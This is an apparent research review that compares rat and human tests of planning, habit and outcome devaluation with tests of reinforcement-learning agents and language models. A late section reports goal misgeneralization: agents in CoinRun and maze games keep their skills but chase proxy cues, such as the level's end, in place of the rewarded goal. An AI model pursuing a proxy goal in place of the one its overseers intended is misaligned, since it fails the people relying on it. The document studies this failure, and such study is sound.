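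Fakhari and colleagues fitted 12 models to the practice trials and used the fitted settings to predict the test. A mixture of a planner and a successor representation described the practice trials well but predicted the test poorly, because the fitting had given nearly all the weight to the successor representation. At the block in the first experiment, a successor representation would continue toward the closed cell with probability 0.63, and the planner with probability 0.03. The planner made the best predictions in the second and third experiments. In the first, a successor representation that searched for short routes did best, but that score covered the whole test, and two thirds of the trials had no block.

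People seem better at adjusting to a changed connection here than in the rewiring experiments. One difference is that here they ran into the block on their way to the goal, so they saw that their expectation was wrong. In Musial and colleagues' task, the test trials ended before the changed part, so nothing unexpected happened on the path from the start. Fakhari and colleagues suggest that a surprise may switch people from stored predictions to planning, although they did not test this. Running the task both with and without such a surprise would test whether a model can plan and whether it does so unprompted.

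### Asking for a lucky result

Chance also changes what actions do, but it is easy to overlook because the usual test tasks contain little of it. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) note in *You Can't Count on Luck* that a deterministic task can be solved by replaying a good sequence of actions. When a task involves chance, conditioned models have a further problem that no amount of data removes.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive what a return-conditioned model learns from unlimited data. If β is the recorded behavior and R is the requested return, the model's policy is

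π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

The model multiplies how often the recorded agent took each action by how much more often than average that action led to R. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula for requests that specify several returns at once.

One of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples offers a safe action and a gamble. With their variable set to 0.1, the safe action always pays 0.9, and the gamble pays 1 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The recorded agent took each half the time. If a user asks for a return of 1:

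- Safe action: 0.5 × 0 / 0.05 = 0
- Gamble: 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1

The model always gambles and gets an average reward of 0.1, when the safe action would have given it 0.9. The safe action never gave a reward of exactly 1, so it doesn't appear in the recordings that match the request. A user who knew to ask for 0.9 would get the safe action every time.

In another of their examples, no requested return makes the model consistently choose the better of two bets. The good bet pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the bad bet pays 1 with probability 0.1, but the recorded agent chose the good bet only 10% of the time. The probability that the agent chose the good bet and received 1 is therefore 0.1 × 0.9, and the probability that it chose the bad bet and received 1 is 0.9 × 0.1. These are equal, so a model asked for a return of 1 picks each bet half the time and averages 0.5, while always choosing the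 good bet would average 0.9. The only other return in the data is 0, and a model asked for 0 almost always chooses the bad bet.

Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on a gamble of this kind. One action always gave a reward of 1. Another gave 1 half the time but averaged −2.5. The recorded agent had taken both equally often, so a third of the recordings with a reward of 1 came from the second action. Even with the requested return that worked best, the trained model averaged −0.02, while CQL, which learns values, chose the action with the certain reward and scored 1.

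The formula also applies to a conditioned model trained on recordings made after contingency degradation. When the outcome is equally likely with and without a press, the fraction equals 1 and the policy equals β, so the model would press as often as the recorded agent did, even though pressing doesn't make the outcome more likely.

### When return conditioning is optimal

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method does work under three conditions:

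- *Return coverage*: the requested return occurred in at least a share α of the recordings from each starting state.
- *Near determinism*: in any state, each action has one usual result, and the chance of a different next state or reward is at most ε.
- *Consistency*: the request falls by the reward received after each move, as it does in the Decision Transformer.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and trajectories of H steps, the average return then falls short of the request by at most

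ε(1/α + 2)H²

For ten steps, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. With ε = 0.01 the limit rises to 12, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum possible return. The policy is optimal if nothing after the start is random, the user asks for the best achievable return, and that return occurs in the data.

Data coverage can be inadequate even in a deterministic world. In the two worlds that Zhou and colleagues used to show that return conditioning can't always stitch, the best return never occurred in the data. In other cases it occurs too rarely to be useful. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic world with four states in which conditioning on a return favors the better first action only if the requested return exceeds half the maximum. For trajectories of 20 steps, fewer than one recording in ten billion would earn that much.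 A method that learns values from single moves needs only enough examples of each move.

The researchers found the same problem in a simulated task where a moving point earned reward in a central region but lost reward in a ring around it. The recordings came from a random walk that usually spent longer in the ring than in the center. The return-conditioned models never learned to earn a positive return.

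### A missing goal, or an answer to another question?

Paster and colleagues describe a conditioned model as answering the question "what action do I typically take next", assuming that the desired outcome will happen. The answer gives the probability of an action given success, but a decision-maker needs the probability of success given an action. In the example with the rarely recorded good bet, half of the successes followed the bad bet, so the model's answer is accurate, but using it to choose a bet is a mistake.

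Of the two examples from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, only the second counts against the idea that the model chooses actions for their effects. In the first, the user asks for a return of exactly 1 and is offered 0.9 or a gamble. Only the gamble can satisfy that request taken literally, so the fault lies in the request and not in the model's choice to gamble. In the second, the literal request is also for a return of 1, but the model takes the bad bet half the time even though the good bet is nine times as likely to deliver that return.

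Even then, the effects of actions have some influence on the model's choices, because the formula includes them alongside the recorded frequencies. An experimenter can separate the influence of effects from that of frequencies by changing how often the recorded agent took each bet while keeping the odds the same. If the good bet makes up half of the recordings, the model chooses it 90% of the time. This falls to 50% if the good bet makes up a tenth of the recordings, and to about 8% if it makes up a hundredth. A planner that had seen enough of both bets would choose the good one every time.

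The network can learn to handle chance events if its training examples are changed, as they were in goal swapping. Paster and colleagues grouped the recordings so that knowing a recording's group did not help predict how chance events would turn out. They then replaced each recording's return with its group's average, so that a lucky gamble carried the same label as an unlucky one. A policy trained on these labels scored 1 on the gamble. Against a chance-driven opponent in Connect Four, it scored 0.99, compared with 0.80 for ordinary return conditioning.

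Luck is only one reason an action may precede success without causing it. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) notes that choices in observational data often correlate with unrecorded causes of the outcome. Suppose a recorded agent pressed a lever only when it saw a light that signaled free food, but the recordings leave out the light. Pressing would appear to bring food, and even a planner that learned its model from these recordings would press. Making the subject press at random times and recording what follows would show that the lever does nothing.

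An experimenter can test a language model on the two questions by listing past bets in the prompt. Suppose the good bet appears 10 times and wins 9, while the bad bet appears 190 times and wins 19. Most of the wins followed the bad bet, but the good bet wins 90% of the time and the bad bet only 10%. A model that repeats whatever usually came before a win will choose the bad bet, and one that compares win rates will choose the good one.

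## Changing what an outcome is worth after learning

An experimenter can also change how much an outcome is worth while leaving the routes and actions the same. In a latent-learning experiment, a rat explores a maze with no food in it, and the experimenter then puts food at the end, which makes the end more valuable to the rat. In outcome devaluation, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then spoils the food so that it is worth less. To respond sensibly to either change, the rat has to combine what it learned earlier about its surroundings with the outcome's current value.

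A habit can't adjust to a change in what an outcome is worth. In the example maze, if G becomes worthless while a Q-learner is elsewhere, its stored value for going from J to A stays the same, so it still goes to A. A planner would change its choice, and an agent using a successor representation usually would too. These tests are therefore best for detecting habits, while tests that rewire the maze's connections are better for distinguishing a planner from a successor representation.

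### Learning the maze before the food arrives

In 1929, Hugh Blodgett published an experiment in which hungry rats ran a six-unit maze once a day. One group found food at the end of the maze from the first day, another from the third day and another from the seventh. The two late groups improved little until they found food, and immediately afterwards their errors dropped sharply.

Tolman and Honzik, who also devised the three-path detour test, ran a larger version in 1930, in a maze with 14 choice points:

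| Group | Food at the end of the maze | Wrong turns |
|---|---|---|
| Always fed | Every day | Fell steadily |
| Never fed | Never | Fell a little, then stayed high |
| Fed late | From day 11 | Matched the never-fed group through day 11, then the always-fed group from day 12 |

The late group first found food at the end of its run on day 11, so day 12 was the first run the food could affect. The always-fed group had needed many rewarded runs to learn the right turn at 14 places, so the late group could hardly have learned them from one meal. The rats must have learned much of the layout earlier, when they had no reason to hurry to the end.

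A stimulus-response theorist could reply that the unfed runs contained some reward. The never-fed rats improved a little, perhaps because reaching the end got them out of the maze. Weak habits might have formed from that reward, and the food might then have made the rats eager enough to act on them. The error curves can't rule this out, because the correct turns were the same before and after the food appeared.

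A choice between two places is a better test, because exploration doesn't have to favor either. In 1949, John Seward let rats explore a T-shaped maze with one white arm and one black arm, and later put food in one of them. These rats learned to choose that arm much faster than rats new to the maze, though their advantage could have come partly from being calmer in a familiar place.

Other experiments of this kind failed. Spence and Lippitt trained thirsty rats in a maze with water on one side and food on the other. When the rats were later hungry, they kept going to the water side. However, pursuing one goal does not always stop a rat from learning where other things are. In a 1952 experiment by Bendig, rats swam through a maze to escape from water and passed food they did not want, and they later found the food faster when hungry. The effect evidently depends on details of the procedure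 that nobody has fully identified.

The evidence from brain damage is also mixed. According to *Latent learning*, a 1968 experiment found no latent learning in rats with hippocampal damage, while a 1982 experiment suggested that some forms survive such damage. Researchers have also reported latent learning in children, in zebrafish, and in mice tested in a water maze.

### Making the food worthless

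Devaluation starts from a trained action. Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, describe an early version by Christopher Adams:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter lets the rat eat the food and then gives it lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The rat comes to dislike the food.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the experimenter counts the presses.
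4. The experimenter compares this count with that of rats whose food kept its value.

The experimenters induce nausea away from the lever and deliver no food during the test, so an unpleasant result can't directly weaken the habit of pressing. But any rat will eventually stop pressing a lever that delivers nothing, so a decline alone proves little, which is why the fourth step includes a comparison. The early minutes are the most informative because the rats have not yet learned that no food is coming.

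Moderately trained rats pressed less for the spoiled food. Rats trained long after they had learned the task kept pressing, and psychologists came to treat this persistence as the defining feature of a habit. The usual explanation is that the brain has a goal-directed system and a habit system, and repetition gradually shifts control from the first to the second.

Smith and Graybiel add that habits can form without extra training if the food follows a *variable interval schedule*, in which the first press after an unpredictable delay delivers food. Pressing twice as fast produces hardly any more food, so the rat experiences only a weak relation between its pressing and the food it gets. Under a ratio schedule, which delivers food after a certain number of presses, pressing twice as fast produces twice as much.

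A rat that persists may still know about the outcome. When researchers disrupted the sensorimotor part of the striatum, or the infralimbic cortex, a frontal region, habitual behavior became sensitive to the outcome again. The rats in the plus maze likewise went back to the food's location when the experimenters silenced the caudate nucleus.

### Five attempts to train habits into people

Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that overtraining had the same effect on people. Their participants pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. After one day of training, people pressed less for that snack, but after three days of training they kept pressing for it.

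de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce habits through longer training and failed each time:

| Experiment | People | Outcome | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | Avoiding a shock | 2 or 33 trials per cue | The experimenters disconnected one wrist's electrodes |
| 1B | 72 | Avoiding a loud noise | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | They removed one earpiece |
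| 2 | 43 | Coins worth points | 32 or 160 trials per cue | They announced that some coins now cost points |
| 3A | 64 | M&Ms and Fritos | 1 or 3 days | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| 3B | 51 | M&Ms and popcorn | 1 or 3 days | As in 3A |

In the shock experiment, people cut their responses by 74% on the side that could no longer shock them and by 2% on the other. In Experiment 3A, a close copy of the 2009 study, the three-day group made about 8,600 presses in training and the one-day group made about 1,900. Both groups reduced their pressing for the snack they had eaten by similar amounts.

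A failure to find an effect can mean that there is none or that the experiment was too weak to detect it. To distinguish these possibilities, De Wit and colleagues used a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. In Experiments 2 and 3A, the data were about four times as probable if extra training made no difference to people's sensitivity than if it did. In Experiment 1A, the ratio was less than two. The noise experiment's data slightly favored a difference, although the group with the most training was about as sensitive as the group with the least. Together, the five experiments are moderate evidence against a large effect in tasks like these, but they don't show that people never form habits.

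People may form habits and then override them. Later experimenters gave people too little time to think, and some of their responses were habitual. When the same people had longer to prepare, they responded according to their goals. An experimenter could test a language model in a similar way by running the devaluation test twice, once letting the model reason in writing and once requiring an immediate answer.

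### People who still wanted the outcome

Two other groups, led by Pool and by Gera, repeated the snack experiment and also found no effect of longer training, but they interpreted this differently. Most of their participants had not reduced their pressing for the devalued snack in either condition, so both groups concluded that the task produces habits within one day and that further training cannot strengthen them.

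Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. Participants didn't have to eat their winnings during the test, so someone who was full could keep earning M&Ms for later. Others might have stopped eating out of embarrassment before they were full. In both cases, they would be pressing the key to get the food rather than out of habit.

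The usual measure can't tell the two apart. It subtracts the change in pressing for the devalued outcome from the change for the outcome that kept its value:

index = (valued after − valued before) − (devalued after − devalued before)

Suppose someone presses both keys three times a second in training. If the rate for the devalued snack then drops to one while the rate for the other snack stays at three, the index is 0 − (−2) = 2. If both rates stay at three, the index is 0, whether the person is acting from habit or still likes the snack.

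Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth money. After training, the students read that collecting gold would now reduce their winnings. Of the 123 students, 16 were excluded because they had not learned which picture went with which outcome and so could not have known which key to avoid. Of the remaining 107, 71 were in a cluster that clearly adjusted to the change, and most of the other 36 also adjusted somewhat. Longer training did not make apparent habits more common. The adjusting cluster included 77% of the students with three days of training and 56% of those with one day.

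Students whose liking for the two outcomes differed more after the announcement also changed their pressing more (a correlation of 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same relation when they reanalyzed the two snack datasets, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. Changes in hunger had no clear relation to pressing in either dataset.

This is good evidence that incomplete devaluation can make a goal-directed action look like a habit. It's weaker evidence that incomplete devaluation explains most of the earlier cases, since correlations of this size leave most of the differences between people unexplained. The new procedure also differs from the earlier ones in making gold harmful after the announcement, not merely worthless, which gave people a stronger reason to override any habit they had.

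Before calling a machine's persistent action a habit, a tester has to verify that the machine has learned which action brings which outcome, and that the outcome has lost its value for the machine. Offering the outcome directly, beside an alternative, would check the loss of value.

### A reward that changes in one corner

The closest counterpart for reinforcement-learning agents is the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) setup. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) bases it on experiments that neuroscientists use to detect model-based behavior in people and animals. The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. A one-way boundary surrounds T1, so an agent that starts inside the boundary can finish only at T1.

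| Phase | Where the agent starts | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anywhere | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | Only inside the boundary around T1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Anywhere | 1 | 2 |

In phase 2, the agent learns that T1 has lost most of its value, but it learns this only from positions close to T1. Everywhere else, it has to infer that it should now head for T2.

Van Seijen and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.97, so each extra move reduced the value of a reward by 3%. At that rate, a reward of 4 is worth more than a reward of 2 unless it is at least 23 moves farther away, because 0.97²³ is just under ½. After the change, T2's reward was twice T1's, so T2 was the better goal unless it was at least 23 moves farther away than T1. The grid was only 25 cells long, so this local change reversed the best direction at most positions.

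To score an agent, van Seijen and colleagues repeatedly paused its training in phase 3 and recorded the fraction f of test runs that ended at T2 in time. The *LoCA regret* adds up 1 − f over these pauses, each multiplied by the number of training steps between pauses. An agent that has already worked out the change in phase 2 scores zero. For comparison, they calculated the same quantity for agents that began the changed task with no earlier training:

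| Method | No earlier training | After phases 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model, full planning | 7,290 | 0 |
| The same, with irrelevant information added | 32,980 | 0 |
| Learned model, updating only the current state's value | 10,250 | 1,720 |
| Sarsa(λ), model-free | 30,090 | 14,920 |
| Q-learning, model-free | 68,250 | 39,520 |

Without earlier training, Sarsa(λ) and the planner with irrelevant information learned at nearly the same speed. After phases 1 and 2, the planner needed no further training, while Sarsa(λ) still needed much more. How quickly a system learns one task is therefore a poor indicator of whether it plans.

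Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero, which combines neural networks with search and had done very well on Atari games. It did not adapt effectively, even on a simple task. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the setup and tested two more model-based methods in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They scored agents during phase 2, because any learner can discover the change in phase 3. They counted an agent as non-adaptive only if it had first mastered the original task.

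PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn a model of the world from images and use it to choose actions. The task was to move a jointed arm to one of two targets in opposite corners, and neither agent adapted when the value of reaching a target changed.

DreamerV2's learned reward maps suggest why. Like many such agents, it trains on stored past experience, called a replay buffer. When the buffer still contained experience from phase 1, the old rewards mixed with the new ones and the model kept overestimating the reward at T1. When Wan and colleagues replaced the buffer's contents at the start of phase 2, the model learned the right reward for T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. Neural networks often lose old knowledge when they are trained mostly on something new, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

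Wan and colleagues also identified two ways an agent can fail even with a suitable memory. First, it may update the values of only the states it is currently visiting, so what it learns about T1 never changes the values of distant states. They think this is part of MuZero's problem. Second, it may learn a model whose predictions depend on its past behavior. One of their simple agents predicted the state two moves ahead from only the current state and the first move, so its prediction relied on the second move being the usual one.

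A successor representation would have similar trouble here, as in policy revaluation, because the agent rarely goes to T2 by the end of phase 1. In this respect, LoCA is a harder test than devaluing a lever's food, where the rat only has to stop pressing.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, fixed the memory problem with a small change to the replay buffer. When a new entry arrives, their buffer discards the oldest entry near it, rather than the oldest overall as an ordinary full buffer does. New experience near T1 therefore replaces old experience there and leaves the rest in place. A separate network learns to classify two states as neighbors if the agent can get from one to the other in a single move. With this buffer, a deep version of Dyna adapted to the local change, and PlaNet and DreamerV2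 adapted much better than before.

DreamerV2 had looked insensitive to a changed outcome, as an overtrained rat does, but better data alone improved its behavior substantially. Much of the earlier failure came from errors in its model. An agent that plans with a wrong model can easily look as if it is acting from habit.

Scores can also mislead by making a habitual agent look better than agents that have begun to adapt. In one of Wan and colleagues' grids, Sarsa(λ) earned more in phase 2 than two agents with learned models. It kept going to T1 and collecting the reduced reward of 1, while the other two had begun to change course but mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing.

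### Objects passed but never sought

*Latent learning* tests the opposite change, in which something previously unimportant becomes the goal. Each maze contained 20 objects. In training, 15 served as targets, and the agent only ever passed by the other five. These five differed from maze to maze, so an agent could learn from other mazes what a request for a given object meant.

One group of agents learned by trial and error from images in 3,072 mazes. Another learned to imitate the best routes in 100 mazes drawn with text characters. Both groups did much worse on held-out objects than on familiar targets from new starting points, and they probably succeeded some of the time by wandering until the object appeared. During training, both groups also had to predict or reconstruct what they saw, so they had not ignored the objects they passed.

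The researchers then added a memory consisting of several past episodes, correctly chosen for relevance by a program and placed in the agent's input during both training and testing. Success on the held-out objects rose significantly for both kinds of agent, though it stayed far below success on familiar targets. Similar experiments with sentences showed a larger benefit. A network that had learned a fact in the form "X contains Y" almost never answered the reverse question correctly, but it usually did when its input included the relevant training sentence.

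It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from flexible use of memory. For the imitating agents, the program retrieved only episodes from the same maze that included the requested object and began at or near the agent's current position. Each such episode contains a route to the object, so the agent could get there by copying the first part. In this version, the program therefore did much of the route-finding. A harder test would supply only episodes that reach the object from other starting positions.

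The agents also had to learn how to use a memory. Those that learned by trial and error normally pursued five targets in a row in each maze, which rewarded them for remembering what they had just seen. When the researchers gave them only one target per episode, retrieval no longer led to success on held-out objects. Reducing the number of mazes from 3,072 to 100 also severely hurt performance.

Goal relabelling is another way to close the gap. It would turn every object the agent passed into a training goal, so an imitator could then recall the answer from training. *Latent learning* accepts that enriching the training data can work, but notes that someone has to guess in advance which goals will matter. An agent that uses retrieval can wait until the goal is known.

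These agents resemble Spence and Lippitt's thirsty rats more than Blodgett's rats, because the agents were always heading for something else when they passed the objects. An agent that first explored without any target would match the original experiments more closely.

### Language models trained without reward

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, claim to have found the same phenomenon in language models. In ordinary reward training, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. Before this ordinary training, they added an unrewarded phase in which every answer got the same credit. Training in that phase made the model's own answers more probable, within limits on how far the model could drift from its original behavior.

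These are the average scores, in percent, on six sets of mathematics problems:

| Model | Before | Unrewarded only | Rewarded only | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

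The unrewarded phase helped every model, but the benefit that remained after reward training was small. The largest difference, 3.1 points for Qwen 1.5B, came mostly from two competition exams of 30 and 40 problems, on which the model solved five more problems in total.

The parallel with rats is loose. Blodgett's rats learned where the passages led but showed little of that knowledge until they found food. These models received no new information from any environment, and their scores rose before they received any reward. They may have become more consistent at what they could already do. Llama 8B, for example, rose from 23% to 64% on grade-school problems, and that gain could come largely from stating answers in the expected form. Xiong and colleagues also prove that unrewarded training improves performance, but the proof assumes that the answers this training favors tend to be better.

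An experimenter could test latent learning, in the sense used here, by letting a language model wander through a text maze with no assigned goal, training it on a record of its moves, and only then giving it a location to reach.

### A devaluation test for a language-model agent

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a full devaluation experiment, not yet run, for an agent built on a language model. Schulz and Scheuber are interested in compulsive behavior, because people with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often keep responding for outcomes that have become worthless. One theory is that their habits have grown too strong. Another is that they know too little about what each action brings, or make too little use of what they know. Schulz and Scheuber note that de Wit and colleagues took their five failures as support for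 the second theory.

The agent first learns by trial and error to give certain responses to certain cues, each earning a particular outcome. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for a long time. The experimenter then devalues an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it, or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The test that follows gives no feedback. If the agent keeps responding, the two theories predict different results in three further comparisons:

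| Theory | Brief and long training | Knowledge of which response earns what | Silencing the path from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Similar persistence after both | Impaired | Does not restore sensitivity |
| Excess habit | Persistence only after long training | Intact | Restores sensitivity |

This design has an advantage over any experiment with rats or people because the two agents are copies that differ only in how long they trained. Schulz and Scheuber put most weight on the last column. A language model has been trained on text about habits and could use that knowledge to produce the expected behavior, whereas silencing part of the network changes the agent without changing its input. But this comparison requires finding separate goal-directed and habitual parts inside the network, which may not exist.

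The two ways of devaluing the outcome would test somewhat different abilities. If the experimenter tells the agent that blue tokens are worthless, the agent has to connect a sentence in its input with an association stored during training. *Latent learning* suggests that models can fail to make such connections even when they have both pieces of information, so the knowledge test is essential. If the experimenter sets the reward to zero, the agent should receive the tokens without giving the trained response, just as the rats had to be made nauseous away from the lever.

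The design would also benefit from the check missing from the snack experiments. After the devaluation phase, the experimenter could offer the agent a choice between a blue token and a token that kept its value. If the agent still takes the blue one, the devaluation failed, and the agent's persistence isn't evidence for or against habit.

### When the wanted outcome is an input

In all these experiments, the outcome was valuable to the subject because of its own training or bodily needs. With a conditioned model, the user instead specifies the desired outcome in each request. If the user asks for a lower return, the model may earn less, but the reward has not become less valuable to the model.

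The Decision Transformer shows the difference. The tasks in which its return closely followed the request included the game Pong and two simulated-robot tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker. In the game Seaquest, a request above the best recorded return could even produce a higher score than any in the data. Suppose that a task allows returns of up to 100, and compare three idealized systems:

| System | Request for 20 | Request for 80 |
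|---|---|---|
| Looks up recordings by their return | About 20 | About 80 |
| Plans how to collect the requested return | About 20 | About 80 |
| Always prefers more reward | As near 100 as it can get | As near 100 as it can get |

A close match between requested and achieved returns therefore counts against a standing preference for reward, since a system with that preference would pursue high returns even when asked for low ones. We would expect this match from a system that follows requests, whether by lookup or by planning.

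The preference for high returns comes from whoever makes the request, not from the model. In the shortest-path experiment, Chen and colleagues introduced the preference for short routes through a factor they applied to the model's predicted returns. Reversing that factor would have made the same network favor long routes without changing anything it had learned.

To devalue an outcome for a conditioned model, the experimenter has to keep the request the same and change what satisfies it. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' task could serve as a template. Suppose the recordings show agents collecting gold and diamonds, each worth one point, and the request is always for ten points. Before the test, the experimenter makes each piece of gold subtract a point. A model that chooses actions for their effects should then collect only diamonds. One that looks up recordings with a return of ten will collect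 both, as the recorded agents did.

Most conditioned models have no input that could represent the new price. The experimenter could add a list of current prices as an input and, during training, vary the prices of other objects while keeping the price of gold fixed. The model could then learn what a price means without any practice at avoiding gold.

Testing without reward creates a problem for models like the Decision Transformer, because the request normally falls by each reward received. If the agent collects a diamond and the experimenter withholds the point, the request stays at ten instead of dropping to nine. The model then receives an input that never followed a collected diamond in training. Subtracting the true reward would avoid this but reveal the new values, since collecting gold would raise the request to eleven. The safest evidence comes from the choices the model makes before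 the first reward is due.

A fixed request is easier to arrange with a language model. An experimenter can tell the model to earn as much money as possible, let it learn that gold and diamonds both earn money, and then tell it that gold now loses money. If the model switches to diamonds, it has used the new value to serve the instruction, but the instruction is still what made money matter. In Schulz and Scheuber's design, no instruction has to mention the outcome. If the agent in that design stopped responding once the outcome became worthless, it would be reacting to the loss of something its training had made worth pursuing.

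## Ruling out misleading cues, familiar test items and lack of ability

An experimenter can misread the result of even a well-designed probe trial. A subject that reached the goal may have followed a cue that usually accompanies the goal, or it may have met the same test before. A subject that failed may have been pursuing the goal but navigated too poorly to reach it.

### Cues that usually accompany the goal

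As with the lamp in the sunburst maze, the experimenter has to separate the cue from the goal and see which one the subject follows.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents that play simple video games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right end, and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded.

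Three more games gave similar results:

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | A yellow line anywhere | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

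The 89% excludes mazes where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. In the last game, only chests earn reward and each chest uses up one key, so half the keys in the test were useless.

Counting coins alone would have hidden the agent's failure to pursue the coin in CoinRun. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way, and it got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. But a program that only ran and jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The trained agent's extra 3.6 points may come from avoiding lava and monsters. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. A version retrained to seek the coin got it in 71.70% of levels and went back for a coin it had passed. The first agent's 59.13% is therefore a poor score, since it is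 much closer to the result of ignoring the coin than to the result of pursuing it.

Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by calculating how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

Even after separating the coin from the right-hand end, the experimenters did not know which feature of the end attracted the agents. An agent that tries to keep moving right and one that tries to reach the end wall behave the same way until someone changes the wall. The experimenters made the wall permeable, and the agent passed through and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The critic, the part of the agent's network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable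 difference to them. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

### Choosing trials that separate the goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if the intended goal and its substitute require different behavior. In its version of the key game, most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests are not distinguishing, since an agent that also values keys still opens chests. Most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests are distinguishing, because collecting every key requires long detours. The researchers sorted the levels by these counts without checking which objects the agent could reach. In a small maze, an experimenter can do better by computing the best route for each candidate goal and keeping only the mazes where the routes differ at the first fork.

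A little variety in training can stop an agent from relying on a cue. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this reliance. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere. The cheese maze needed more variety, as agents kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region.

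### A preference that depended on the random seed

The agent may choose the yellow gem over the red line because it can see the gem more often, rather than because it prefers color to shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that the game shrinks each picture before passing it to the agent, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time.

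The researchers redrew the objects so that both stayed visible, and their first agent still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the training levels. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many of these agents chose the line and others chose the gem.

The explanation is that the network receives a picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow shows up in both red and green. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel would go to a green line, while one that used the red channel would go to the gem. How strongly an agent preferred green lines to red ones accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line, so neither "prefers color" nor "prefers shape" describes the behavior well.

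Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found that an agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of trials already indicates a full preference. Among another 512 agents that differed only in random seed, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A test of one network is therefore weak evidence about its training method.

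### Familiar test items

Mazes, planning puzzles and accounts of Tolman's experiments appear in the text that language models learn from, so a model that solves a detour problem may be recalling the answer. This is the same problem as the leaked start-goal pairs in D4RL, but few outsiders can search a language model's training text to check. Experimenters instead generate new items, or rename the parts of existing items or rotate them.

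Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks from eight kinds of planning puzzle. Some involved rearranging as many as 477 blocks. A program checked every plan, and the models could not use outside tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the best conventional planning program solved 234.

The model could not have seen the solutions to these tasks, but it could have learned a general method for this kind of puzzle. In the block puzzles, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the required stacks. This well-known method works for any arrangement and does not involve comparing where alternative moves lead.

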